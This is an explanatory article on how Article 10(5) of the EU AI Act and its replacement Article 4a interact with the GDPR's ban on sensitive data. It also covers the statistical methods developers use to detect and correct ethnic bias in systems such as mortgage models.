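# Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act: sensitive data for bias detection, and the providers it left out

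## The GDPR's ban on sensitive data and the problem it creates for bias testing

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 10(5) would have let companies that build "high-risk" AI systems, such as credit-scoring or recruitment software, use sensitive personal data, for instance on ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias in those systems. It did not cover companies behind other systems, such as dating apps. On 27 July 2026, six days before Article 10(5) was due to apply, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or AI Omnibus, deleted it and moved the permission to a new Article 4a, which also covers other systems and the organisations that use them. Such a permission is needed because of an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR (Regulation (EU) 2016/679), which has governed the use of personal data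 in the EU since 2018.

The standard example of the problem is a bank that uses an AI system to decide who gets a mortgage. The bank doesn't want to discriminate, but it suspects that the system rejects applicants of one ethnic group more often than others. To check, it has to compare decisions across groups, which requires knowing each applicant's ethnicity. Typically it doesn't know, and the GDPR in principle forbids it to find out. The lawyer Marvin van Bekkum, who sets out this case in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2025), adds that keeping ethnicity out of the model doesn't solve the problem. A postcode can serve as a proxy, a neutral-looking attribute that predicts ethnicity, and nobody can tell whether it does so without ethnicity data.

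### Indirect discrimination

The bank has a legal reason to care, because EU law prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as ethnicity, as when a programmer makes a system reject all women. The more likely problem with a mortgage model that never receives the applicant's ethnicity is indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, this occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage compared with others, without an objective justification. Such a justification requires a legitimate aim pursued by appropriate and necessary means.

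The definition does not require intent. Van Bekkum (2026) points out in *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence*, in a chapter based on joint work with the law professor Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, that an organisation is liable even if it did not realise that its system was discriminating. It may, however, be able to justify the disadvantage. A bank has a legitimate aim in lending to people who will repay, and some criteria that weigh more heavily on one group may be justified. But the bank can hardly argue that a disadvantage is proportionate when it does not know how large the disadvantage is.

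### The ban in Article 9

The obstacle is Article 9(1) GDPR, which prohibits the processing of "special categories of personal data", usually called "sensitive data". These categories form a closed list: health, sex life and sexual orientation, racial or ethnic origin, religious and philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, genetic data, and biometric data processed to identify a person uniquely. Processing includes collecting and storing data as well as analysing them, so the bank would break the ban by putting an ethnicity question on its form, whatever it meant to do with the answers.

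Guessing a person's sensitive traits does not avoid the ban either. For ethnicity, beliefs and several other subjects, the ban extends to data "revealing" the trait, which covers inference, according to van Bekkum's thesis. On that reading, a bank that used software to estimate its customers' ethnic origins from their surnames would be producing sensitive data.

Lawmakers wrote the ban partly to prevent discrimination, which makes its effect on bias testing awkward. The idea goes back at least to 1973, when the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation, resolved that computer files in the private sector should generally not record information that might lead to unfair discrimination. The United Nations' 1990 guidelines on computerised personal files put their rule on sensitive data under the title "principle of non-discrimination". *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023),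 a paper on monitoring automated systems, describes the reasoning as "preventive protection against discrimination", since an organisation cannot hold a person's religion against her if it cannot learn what her religion is.

That reasoning works well for a prejudiced loan officer but much less well for a statistical model, which can disadvantage a group through postcodes and employment histories even if nobody has recorded who belongs to the group. The lack of a record doesn't protect the group, and it hides the harm. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) acknowledges that the GDPR's ban can contribute to protection against discrimination, but that it may also leave many organisations without the data they would need to mitigate discrimination by their own systems.

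The ban still has a purpose, because ethnicity records can leak, and an organisation that holds them for one purpose may use them for another. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) note in *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* that the EU's Court of Justice regards merely storing personal data as an interference with the rights to privacy and data protection. The bank's customers have an interest both in being treated fairly and in the bank not keeping a register of their origins.

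### Which protected characteristics are also sensitive data

The conflict arises only for some kinds of discrimination. The EU's discrimination directives protect six characteristics, four of which are also sensitive data under the GDPR. The other two are age and gender.

| Trait | Where the EU directives protect it | Sensitive data under Article 9(1) GDPR? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Racial or ethnic origin | Employment, goods and services, and some other fields | Yes |
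| Religion or belief | Employment | Yes |
| Disability | Employment | Yes, as health data |
| Sexual orientation | Employment | Yes |
| Gender | Employment, goods and services | No |
| Age | Employment | No |
| Political opinions, trade union membership, genetic and biometric data | Not protected as such | Yes |

A mortgage is a service, so the directives require the bank to avoid discrimination by both gender and ethnicity. The bank can test its model for a gender gap under the ordinary rules of the GDPR, often with data it already has, but testing for an ethnic gap requires data covered by the Article 9 ban. The problem is wider for an employer, because all six characteristics count in hiring and the ban blocks the data for four of them.

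The line between the GDPR's special categories of data and the characteristics protected by non-discrimination law is not always clear. In some circumstances, information about age or gender could count as health, biometric or genetic data if a court read those terms broadly. Trade union membership or a genetic record may also correlate strongly enough with a protected characteristic to reveal it. National law can add protected characteristics too. The Dutch equal treatment act, for example, covers political conviction, which no EU directive protects.

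### The exceptions other than consent

Article 9(2) lists the exceptions to the ban. *GDPR Article 9*, a short summary by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, counts ten. Most are no use to a developer who wants to test for bias, because they concern matters such as medical care, public health and a person's vital interests. A few look more promising.

One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves. Someone who states her religion on an open social media profile may well meet that test. But the bank would need such statements from a broad range of its applicants, and those who publish their religion or ethnicity are unlikely to resemble those who don't. The exception also doesn't cover what the bank infers from a surname or photograph, because the applicant hasn't made her origins public herself.

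Commentators on the GDPR read the exception for legal claims as requiring a concrete claim, or at least some sign that one is imminent. On that reading, a bank could not rely on it merely because it tests its model to avoid being sued. A further exception, for obligations in employment and social security law, applies only in those fields and only where a law or collective agreement authorises the processing.

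The two remaining exceptions that could in principle allow bias testing are scientific or statistical research, under Article 9(2)(j), and "substantial public interest", under Article 9(2)(g). Both require the processing to have a basis in EU or member state law, so a company cannot simply decide for itself that its audit counts as research or serves the public interest. A law under Article 9(2)(g) must also be proportionate to its aim, respect the essence of the right to data protection, and contain suitable and specific measures to safeguard the people whose data are used.

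For years, as far as van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius could establish, neither the EU nor any of its current member states adopted an exception for using sensitive data to counter discrimination. The Fundamental Rights Agency, an EU body, suggested in 2013, while the GDPR was still in draft, that the text should expressly allow the collection of sensitive data for this purpose, but the EU did not follow the suggestion. The United Kingdom, then still a member, passed an exception in its Data Protection Act 2018 on the basis of substantial public interest. In 2020 the Dutch government announced plans to permit the use of sensitive data in developing algorithms in certain cases, to the extent needed to counter discrimination, but van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius found no such exception in Dutch law. They list Bahrain, Curaçao, Ghana, Jersey, Sint Maarten and South Africa as places outside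 the EU with a comparable rule.

Some scholars of discrimination law have suggested that the GDPR does not prevent the collection of equality data, and one wrote of a need to "myth bust" the belief that it does. Van Bekkum's thesis reports finding no detailed argument for the scholars' view, and given the wording of Article 9, it is hard to see what the argument would be for a private company without valid consent. The legislature's later conduct also suggests that the GDPR is an obstacle. In the AI Omnibus, the European Union described bias detection and correction as a substantial public interest and referred to the need to "extend the legal basis" to more organisations, which would have been unnecessary if they already had one.

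Even if a valid exception applies, the bank also needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6 GDPR, as does anyone the GDPR covers who processes personal data, sensitive or not. For a private company, the most likely basis is its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the interests of the people concerned.

### Why consent often fails

Most developers would think first of explicit consent, which is also the first exception on the list. It requires no new legislation, and the bank could simply ask for it.

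The GDPR sets a high standard for consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. People must express it by a statement or a clear affirmative act, so silence does not count. The "freely given" requirement causes the most difficulty. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), which carry weight because the Board brings together the EU's data protection authorities, treat consent as invalid if people have no real choice, feel compelled to agree, or will suffer negative consequences for refusing. If an organisation makes consent a non-negotiable part of its terms and conditions, that consent is presumed not to be freely given.

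The preamble to the GDPR singles out cases of "clear imbalance" between the two sides, with public authorities as the main example. The European Data Protection Board adds employers, whose staff and job applicants can give free consent only in exceptional circumstances, where refusing has no adverse consequences at all. The Board says imbalances of power can also occur elsewhere, and gives substantial extra costs as an example of a consequence that makes consent unfree.

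A mortgage application fits that description fairly well. The applicant wants something that only the lender can grant, and she may suspect that an unanswered question will count against her. The bank can promise that it won't, but she cannot check. In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that consent in this situation would generally not be voluntary enough to be valid. The guidelines still leave room for consent where refusing truly has no negative consequences.

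An organisation could reduce the pressure by asking later. The employer in the recruitment example might approach rejected candidates after it has filled the post, when they have nothing left to lose by refusing. The bank could likewise wait until it has made its decision. But more people will refuse when refusing is easier, and this creates a second, non-legal difficulty because those who agree may differ from those who don't.

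Some invented figures show how misleading this can be. Suppose 1,000 majority and 200 minority applicants apply for a mortgage, and the bank rejects 200 of the majority applicants and 60 of the minority applicants. The true refusal rates are 20% and 30%. The bank then asks everyone to state their ethnicity. Half of the applicants agree, whatever the outcome of their application, except among the rejected minority applicants, who have the most reason to distrust the bank. Only 10 of those 60 agree. The bank now has data on 500 majority applicants, 100 of them rejected, and 80 minority applicants, 10 of them rejected. The refusal rates in this sample are 20% and 12.5%, so a model that disadvantages the minority appears to favour it.

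Real refusals may not follow this pattern, and they could exaggerate a gap as easily as hide one. The bank would not know which had happened, because it has no ethnicity data on the people who declined. People may also withdraw consent after the test has begun, which could change the sample.

Consent can still work where power is more equal between the two sides and enough people agree. A dating app has less power over its users than a bank has over someone who needs a house, though the users who consent may still be an unrepresentative sample. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Fairness versus Privacy* reports that, in practice, sensitive data are often completely unavailable for bias detection or of poor quality, for a mix of privacy, legal and ethical reasons.

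### Where the AI Act comes in

Article 10(5) was meant to be the EU law that Article 9(2)(g) GDPR calls for, but its permission depended on how the AI Act classifies systems. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans some practices, and the AI Omnibus added a ban on generating realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Among the systems it permits, high-risk systems carry the heaviest duties. A system can be high-risk because it is covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, education, law enforcement and the assessment of creditworthiness. Certain other systems only have to meet transparency rules, such as marking AI-generated content. Most other systems, including dating apps, face few specific duties under the Act.

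The Act also distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A bank that builds its own mortgage model and uses it is both. A bank that rents a finished model from a software company is normally only a deployer, though it can become the provider of a high-risk system by modifying it substantially. Article 10(5) applied to providers of high-risk systems, so only the first bank could have relied on it, even if both banks had the same concern about the same model.

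The Omnibus replaced the permission to use sensitive data for bias detection. It also postponed the duty to examine data for bias, which the permission was meant to help providers meet. For a high-risk mortgage model, the permission now takes effect about sixteen months before the duty.

- **1 August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force, with its rules to apply in stages.
- **24 July 2026:** The AI Omnibus appears in the EU's Official Journal.
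- **27 July 2026:** The Omnibus enters into force. It deletes Article 10(5) and inserts Article 4a.
- **2 August 2026:** The original start date for Article 10, including paragraph 5.
- **2 December 2027:** The new start date for Article 10 where a system is high-risk because of Annex III. For systems that fall under the product laws in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028.

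## How developers use sensitive data to find and correct bias

In a hypothetical example, a lender used an AI system to decide 10,000 loan applications, 9,000 from a majority group and 1,000 from an ethnic minority. The system approved 60% of the majority applicants (5,400 people) and 45% of the minority applicants (450 people). The example assumes for now that the lender knows every applicant's ethnicity.

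### Why deleting the ethnicity column does not help

Deleting ethnicity from the data and retraining the model can leave the bias in place. A model learns from past cases which attributes go with the outcome it has to predict. If that outcome is more common in one ethnic group, every attribute that differs between the groups carries some of the same information as ethnicity. Machine learning is designed to find such relations, including complicated ones. According to *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), an accurate model will reproduce the association between group and outcome even after the developer has removed the most obvious proxies.

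Van Bekkum describes how to test for proxies, using a fictional version of a real Dutch case. A government agency wants to catch students who live with their parents but claim the higher grant for living away from home. Its system uses a student's type of education, age and distance from the parental home, none of which directly records ethnicity. The agency first calculates how strongly each factor correlates with ethnicity. It then tries to predict ethnicity from all three together, because factors that reveal nothing separately can reveal a lot in combination. In the lender's data, for example, minority applicants might mostly rent in one district and mostly own their homes in another. Postcode and home ownership would then predict ethnicity only when combined.

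To run this test, the lender trains a second model to predict ethnicity from the rest of the application form, then tests it on applicants who were not in the training data. Plain accuracy is a poor measure because a model that always predicts "majority" is right in 90% of cases. A better measure takes random pairs of one minority and one majority applicant, and counts how often the model rates the minority applicant as more likely to belong to the minority. A result of 50% is no better than chance, while a result near 100% means that the form reveals ethnicity almost as well as a direct question would.

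A high score shows that the data contain a proxy, but the lending model may not be using it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) tests the lending model more directly. The method splits each decision into the contributions of the separate attributes and tries to predict the person's group from those contributions. If the predictions are better than chance, the model treats the groups differently. This can happen even when approval rates are equal, because the model may favour a group on one attribute and penalise it on another. The difference in treatment may still be justified. Income, for example, may differ between groups and also matter for repayment.

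Lenders in the United States have for years screened variables to find proxies for protected characteristics. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about the practice. Lenders typically first ask whether each variable has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness, and then check whether it correlates strongly with a protected characteristic. One interviewee described lists in which red variables may not enter a model, yellow ones need more analysis and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship to credit.

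### Three measures of the gap

Once the lender has group labels, it can compare outcomes directly. In the formulas below, P(approved | minority) is the share of minority applicants whom the system approved, and the other terms are defined the same way.

- **Difference in selection rates:** P(approved | majority) − P(approved | minority) = 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, a gap of 15 percentage points.
- **Ratio of selection rates:** P(approved | minority) ÷ P(approved | majority) = 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75.
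- **Difference in error rates:** P(refused | minority, would repay) − P(refused | majority, would repay). This compares how often the system wrongly turns away good borrowers. The lender can make the same comparison for bad borrowers whom the system wrongly approves.

The error rates are harder to obtain, because the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could learn this by approving a random sample of applicants, but some of the professionals Weerts interviewed doubted that this is always acceptable, since lending to someone who very probably cannot repay would be irresponsible.

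Suppose the lender knows anyway, and that 60% of majority applicants and 40% of minority applicants would repay. In both groups, the system approves 90% of those who would repay and 15% of those who would not. This produces the approval rates of 60% and 45%, with no difference in error rates between the groups.

### Why the measures conflict

The lender's system now has a 15-point gap in approval rates between the two groups but no gap in error rates. The lender can't equalize approval rates without making the error rates unequal. If it approves 58.5% of each group, the overall rate, it lends to 585 minority applicants, of whom at most 400 would repay. At least 185 of the 600 minority applicants who would not repay then get a loan, so the error rate for those applicants rises from 15% to 31% or more.

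Some algebra shows that the same problem arises with other figures. Let r be the share of a group that would repay, t the share of good borrowers the system approves, and f the share of bad borrowers it approves. The group's selection rate is r × t + (1 − r) × f. If t and f are the same in both groups, the difference in selection rates is (r₁ − r₂) × (t − f), here 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15. When repayment rates differ, this is zero only if t equals f, meaning the system approves bad borrowers as readily as good ones.

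Other measures may lead to yet another conclusion. Among approved applicants, 10% of the majority and 20% of the minority would default, so by this measure the lender is more lenient towards the minority. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, warns of "fairness hacking", in which developers pick whichever metric makes their system look fair.

### Why no measure settles the legal question

Computer scientists often borrow a threshold from US hiring guidelines, the "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.80 suggests discrimination. The lender's ratio of 0.75 falls below that threshold. But Weerts points out that the rule has no legal force in the Netherlands, and that even in the United States it isn't enough by itself to prove or disprove discrimination. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) likewise states in its summary of her research,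 *Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen*, that no generally applicable threshold exists.

Part of the reason is that indirect discrimination concerns people in comparable situations, and the raw gap does not account for whether the applicants are comparable. Suppose that 80% of the majority applicants and 50% of the minority applicants earn above a certain income, and that the system approves 70% of people above that line and 20% of those below it, whatever their ethnicity. The approval rates are again 60% and 45%, but there is no gap within either income band. According to Weerts, scholars generally regard this kind of comparison, if set up properly, as the closest match to the test used by the EU's Court of Justice.

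Even if income explains the gap, the lender must still justify using income, which it cannot do if a reasonable alternative would do less harm. According to Weerts, an alternative can be reasonable even if it costs marginally more or works slightly less well. A gap may therefore be unlawful even when income fully explains it, and a 15-point gap may be lawful if the lender can justify it.

### How precise the result is

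The 15-point gap is also an estimate, since a different batch of applicants would have given a somewhat different figure. With selection rates p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

For the lender's full data, this gives about 3.2 points, so the true gap is probably between 12 and 18 points. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 1,000 minority applicants.

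If the lender has to ask for consent and only one applicant in twenty agrees, it has data on 450 majority and 50 minority applicants. If the approval rates are the same as before, the margin of error is about 14.5 points, so the true gap could be anything from half a point to nearly 30 points. A comparison of minority women with majority men may include only 25 minority women, which increases the margin to about 20 points.

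These margins also don't account for self-selection, which reversed the gap in the earlier mortgage example. Self-selection can distort the result at any sample size, and a larger sample narrows the margins without removing the distortion.

Ferrara criticises the common practice of comparing a single figure with a fixed threshold, because it raises false alarms about small groups and misses real differences in large ones. He proposes statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group and indicate when there are too few data to detect a given gap. But Weerts notes that with thousands of people in each group, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point can be statistically significant and still be too small to matter. When there is real doubt about a variable, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens advises against using it.

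### Correction before, during and after training

If the lender finds a gap it cannot justify, it can intervene at three stages, which *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* and most of the technical literature call pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing.

Before training, the developer changes the data. One widely used method is reweighing, which the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders described in 2012. It leaves every record as it is but makes some count for more than others. The weight for a person in group g with outcome y is

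w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) ÷ P(g, y).

A person's weight is the expected share of people with the same group and outcome if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by their actual share. In the lender's data, 10% of applicants belong to the minority and 58.5% of all applicants were approved, so the expected share of approved minority applicants is 10% × 58.5% = 5.85%. Their actual share is 4.5%, so each gets a weight of 5.85 ÷ 4.5 = 1.30.

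| Group and outcome | Applicants | Weight | Weighted number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minority, approved | 450 | 1.30 | 585 |
| Minority, refused | 550 | 0.75 | 415 |
| Majority, approved | 5,400 | 0.975 | 5,265 |
| Majority, refused | 3,600 | 1.04 | 3,735 |

In the weighted data, the approval rate is 58.5% in both groups (585 of 1,000 and 5,265 of 9,000). The lender then trains a new model on these data, but that model may still approve the two groups at different rates.

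During training, the developer changes what the model optimises. The developer might add a penalty to the usual measure of prediction errors, so that the model minimises prediction errors + λ × the gap in selection rates. A larger λ produces a smaller gap but more errors. Another technique, which *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives as its example of this stage, adds a second model that predicts the sensitive trait from the first model's output. Training then adjusts the first model so that its outputs make the trait harder to predict.

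After training, a developer can adjust the model's decisions without changing the model. The simplest way is to set a different cut-off score for each group. To reach a 58.5% approval rate in both groups, the lender would lower the cut-off for the minority until it approved 135 more people, and raise it for the majority until it approved 135 fewer. This is easy to do, but it makes ethnicity an explicit factor in each decision, which Dutch law, as Weerts describes it, forbids apart from a few exceptions such as positive action. The lender could also equalise the rates at 45% by refusing 1,350 majority applicants it currently approves, but that wouldn't help any applicant.

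A less intrusive option is to train several models without ethnicity and use the ethnicity labels only to compare them. Models for the same task that are about equally accurate can still treat groups differently, so the lender may find one with a smaller gap between groups and little loss of accuracy.

The methods differ in how long the developer needs to know who belongs to which group.

| Use of the group labels | When the developer can discard them |
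| --- | --- |
| Testing for proxies, measuring a gap or comparing finished models | After the test |
| Reweighing | After training, together with the weights |
| A penalty or second model during training | After training |
| A separate cut-off for each group | Never, since every new applicant needs a label |
| Checking the system again in use | After each check, but the next one needs new labels |

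If the lender deletes the ethnicity column after computing the weights for reweighing, the weights still reveal ethnicity. In this example, only approved minority applicants have a weight of 1.30. The table applies only to finished models that don't take ethnicity as an input. If the model does, the lender needs an ethnicity label for every new applicant, whichever method it used.

### How well correction carries over to new data

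Recent studies that test corrected models on people outside the training data mostly find that the gap between groups shrinks but does not disappear. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) simulated 3,000 data sets for each of several combinations of group size and outcome rate. Reweighing roughly halved the difference in selection rates, for instance from 3.8 to 1.7 percentage points. In the simulation that most resembled mortgage lending, where the minority had the lower rate of positive outcomes, the rate of wrongful rejections fell by 11.2 percentage points for the minority and rose by 2.0 points for the majority.

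The results were worse where the minority had the higher rate, as can happen with a disease. Reweighing pulls each group's rate towards the overall average, and a small group's rate has to move further. The model missed 36.8% of minority cases, up from 30.7%. About three-quarters of the apparent gain in equality came from this increase in missed cases. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy and the gap between groups would have seen an improvement.

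The models in this simulation used group membership as an input, which a European lender would normally avoid. Without that input, the correction has to work through proxies, and Ionescu and colleagues caution that its effect may then differ.

Results on real financial data are more erratic. In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) trained three kinds of model on five data sets and tested them on the quarter of the records they had held back. For two of the data sets, the table gives the ratio of women's selection rate to men's, where 1 means equal rates.

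| Data set | Model | Before reweighing | After reweighing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan Credit | Logistic regression | 0.570 | 0.776 |
| Taiwan Credit | Random forest | 0.690 | 0.671 |
| Taiwan Credit | Gradient boosting | 0.721 | 0.771 |
| Adult Income | Logistic regression | 0.320 | 0.632 |
| Adult Income | Random forest | 0.330 | 0.557 |
| Adult Income | Gradient boosting | 0.326 | 0.560 |

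The fall for the random forest on the Taiwanese data is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that reweighing helped. A more aggressive method, which duplicates or drops records near the decision boundary, brought the logistic regression on Adult Income to 1.120, close to equal. But it also widened the gap in error rates between women and men, which shows that the conflict between measures occurs in real data as well as in algebra. Before the correction, women who belonged in the positive class were 0.925 times as likely as such men to be placed in it, and afterwards they were 1.773 times as likely.

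In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that neural networks can look fairer on their training data than on new people, especially when there is little training data. On American criminal justice records, some methods that correct bias during training doubled this discrepancy compared with ordinary training. Drawing half of each training batch from each group helped. With 2,500 training records and gender as the sensitive trait, this cut one method's gap on new data from 9.8 to 0.8 percentage points, but another's only from 13.6 to 12.6.

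*Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared bias correction at the three stages, using synthetic training data with formal privacy protection. In that setting, it found that correction after training remained reliable, while correction at the earlier stages was more fragile.

None of this helps much if the recorded outcomes are wrong. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a lender whose repayment records understate the real creditworthiness of one group. In that simulation, most methods that adjust decisions after training failed to meet any of the fairness criteria. Collecting more data may not help either. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) examines models for intensive care and describes the effect of adding outside records as unpredictable, because the benefit of a larger sample can be offset by the harm from including patients who differ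 from the hospital's own.

Practitioners seem divided about these methods. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found that 44.8% of the public software projects it examined corrected for bias during training and 37.9% before it. But none of the 14 data professionals Weerts interviewed in the Dutch public and semi-public sector reported using such methods, and several were reluctant to. They preferred to find the cause of a gap and fix that. Her report gives the example of an American system that allocated extra medical care by predicting healthcare costs. It gave patients of colour lower risk scores than equally ill white patients, because they were on average less well insured and cost less to treat. Predicting chronic illness instead of costs made the scores less skewed. This approach requires no weights or group-specific cut-offs, but someone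 still had to compare the scores by race to find the problem.

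## What Article 10(5) permitted, to whom and for which biases

A company in the EU that wants to compare an AI system's decisions by ethnicity needs an exception to the ban in Article 9 GDPR. Article 10(5) offered one, subject to six conditions. The final text, which the Council of the European Union published in 2024, allowed "providers" of high-risk AI systems to "exceptionally process special categories of personal data" as far as this was "strictly necessary" for "bias detection and correction". It tied that purpose to points (f) and (g) of Article 10(2), which require providers to look for biases and deal with them.

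### The terms of the permission

Article 10(5) applied only to providers, which excluded deployers, importers, distributors and outside researchers. It covered only high-risk systems, which excluded dating apps and most other systems. Providers had to look for bias, but the word "may" made using sensitive data optional. The word "exceptionally" set no separate test, but it gave courts and data protection authorities a reason to read the permission narrowly in cases of doubt.

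The permission covered only sensitive data, so a provider never needed it to test for a gender or age gap. The AI Act takes its definition of sensitive data from three laws: the GDPR, the equivalent regulation for EU institutions, and the directive on data processing by police and prosecutors. A police force that built its own high-risk system could therefore be a provider under Article 10(5), but its position was less certain than a bank's. The Act's preamble connected the permission to the "substantial public interest" exceptions in the GDPR and in the regulation for EU institutions, but cited no matching exception in the police directive. The preamble to the AI Omnibus now cites one.

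Article 10(5) was unusual within the AI Act, which generally leaves data protection law as it is. Under the preamble, the Act should not be treated as a legal ground for processing personal data unless it specifically provides one. Article 2(7), which preserves the GDPR, made exceptions for only two provisions, Article 10(5) and a rule on projects in supervised test environments. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, shows that Article 4a has since replaced Article 10(5) in that provision.

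### Three kinds of bias

Point (f) of Article 10(2) requires providers to examine their data for possible biases. It describes those biases by the harm they are likely to do:

- Some biases may "affect the health and safety of persons". An example would be diagnostic software that misses skin cancer more often in patients with dark skin.
- Others may "have a negative impact on fundamental rights", such as the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.
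- Others again may "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law", as when a recruitment system ranks applicants of one ethnic origin lower without justification.

The reference to fundamental rights widened the permission considerably. The Charter's list of protected characteristics includes religion, as well as some that the EU directives do not protect at all, such as genetic features and political opinion. A bank that suspected its mortgage model was rejecting Muslims more often than other applicants could therefore probably have tested for this under Article 10(5), although no directive forbids religious discrimination in lending. Although the Charter mainly binds public authorities, and Meding reports a debate about how far it applies between private parties, point (f) applies to private and public providers alike and requires only that a bias is likely to harm fundamental rights.

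The AI Act does not define "bias", so Meding uses a definition that the European Commission used in 2021, under which a bias is a systematic and repeatable error in a computer system that creates unfair outcomes. Van Bekkum thinks the term could cover even a simple calculation error, such as the software fault that led officials to correct the result of a state election in Saxony. He considers the over- or underrepresentation of one group in the data more relevant to Article 10(5).

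Point (f) gives special weight to feedback loops, where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. For instance, if a lending model rejects most applicants from one district, the next model has few examples of good borrowers from that district and may reject even more people there.

Point (g) requires "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases the provider finds. It prescribes no method or fairness measure, and van Bekkum criticises Article 10 for not making clear which biases providers must address. Technical standards may fill part of this gap. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies for procedures to detect and address bias, including discrimination by proxy. But *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, a presentation by Davenport, who convenes one of the working groups, marks the permission to use sensitive data in Article 10(5) as "not being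 standardised currently".

### From "appropriate" safeguards to six conditions

The Commission's 2021 proposal was looser than the final text. It let providers use sensitive data where strictly necessary for "bias monitoring, detection and correction", according to the World Economic Forum's *What the EU is doing to foster human-centric AI* (2021). It required "appropriate" safeguards but had no fixed list of conditions. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2023) noted in *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* that it was unclear who would decide what was appropriate.

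This vagueness was also a legal risk. During negotiations on the proposal, the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran pointed out that the AI Act would need the suitable and specific safeguards that Article 9(2)(g) GDPR requires. Safeguards also partly addressed the arguments against any exception, which appear in IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*.

The European Parliament's compromise text of 11 May 2023 proposed more detailed safeguards. In principle, providers would have to use anonymised or synthetic data. If they needed real sensitive data, they would have to pseudonymise and secure it, limit how long they kept it, and document why they needed it, and they could not pass it to third parties.

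The European Parliament adopted its amendments to the Act on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the procedure, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Meding notes that algorithmic discrimination was not a priority for Parliament's members at first, but by then several amendments dealt with it. For example, Parliament wanted providers to assess risks to "equal access and opportunities", and it wanted the Commission to consider whether a system could "disproportionately affect a particular group of persons" when revising the list of high-risk uses.

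Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023. According to European Sources Online, Parliament formally approved the Act on 13 March 2024, the Council approved it on 21 May, and it was published on 12 July. The final Article 10(5) had six conditions, most of which resemble the safeguards in Parliament's 2023 text. The provider had to find that other data would not suffice, restrict re-use and pseudonymise the data, control who had access, keep the data from other parties, delete them on time, and record why it needed them.

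The final text of Article 10(5) no longer mentioned "monitoring". Van Bekkum considers this a deliberate choice, meant to stop providers from processing sensitive data continuously while a system is in use. The rest of the Act supports this reading, because it regulates monitoring separately. It requires providers of high-risk systems to run a "post-market monitoring system", which collects and reviews experience with a product after its release.

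### Data sets or finished systems

Van Bekkum finds a second limit in the wording, one that would have restricted the permission even before a system's release. Article 10(5) allowed bias detection and correction "in accordance with" points (f) and (g), which belong to a paragraph about "training, validation and testing data sets". He concludes that a provider could use sensitive data only to examine those data sets, and could not collect it to look for biases encoded in the model or biases that arise when someone uses the system in a setting its developer did not design it for.

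On van Bekkum's reading, the lender with 10,000 applications could have checked whether its training data contained enough minority applicants and whether past loan officers had treated them worse. It is much less clear whether it could have run the finished model and compared approval rates, which is the most direct test. A model can also be biased when its data are sound. Meding mentions design decisions in the algorithm as another source of bias, and according to the AI Act's preamble, biases can also arise when a system operates in the real world.

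Some of the wording supports a broader reading. Article 10(5) referred to bias detection and correction "in relation to the high-risk AI systems", not their data sets. The emphasis on feedback loops in point (f) also makes little sense if only a fixed collection of records matters, because a feedback loop requires a system that produces outputs.

The Act's definition of testing data also makes a strict separation difficult. These data are used for an "independent evaluation of the AI system" before its release, so they are meant to show how the finished system performs. For high-risk systems developed without training a model, such as some with hand-written rules, Article 10(6) applied Article 10(2) to (5) only to the testing data. A provider of such a system could check whether its test data represented everyone, but it would learn little about bias in the rules unless it ran the data through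 them.

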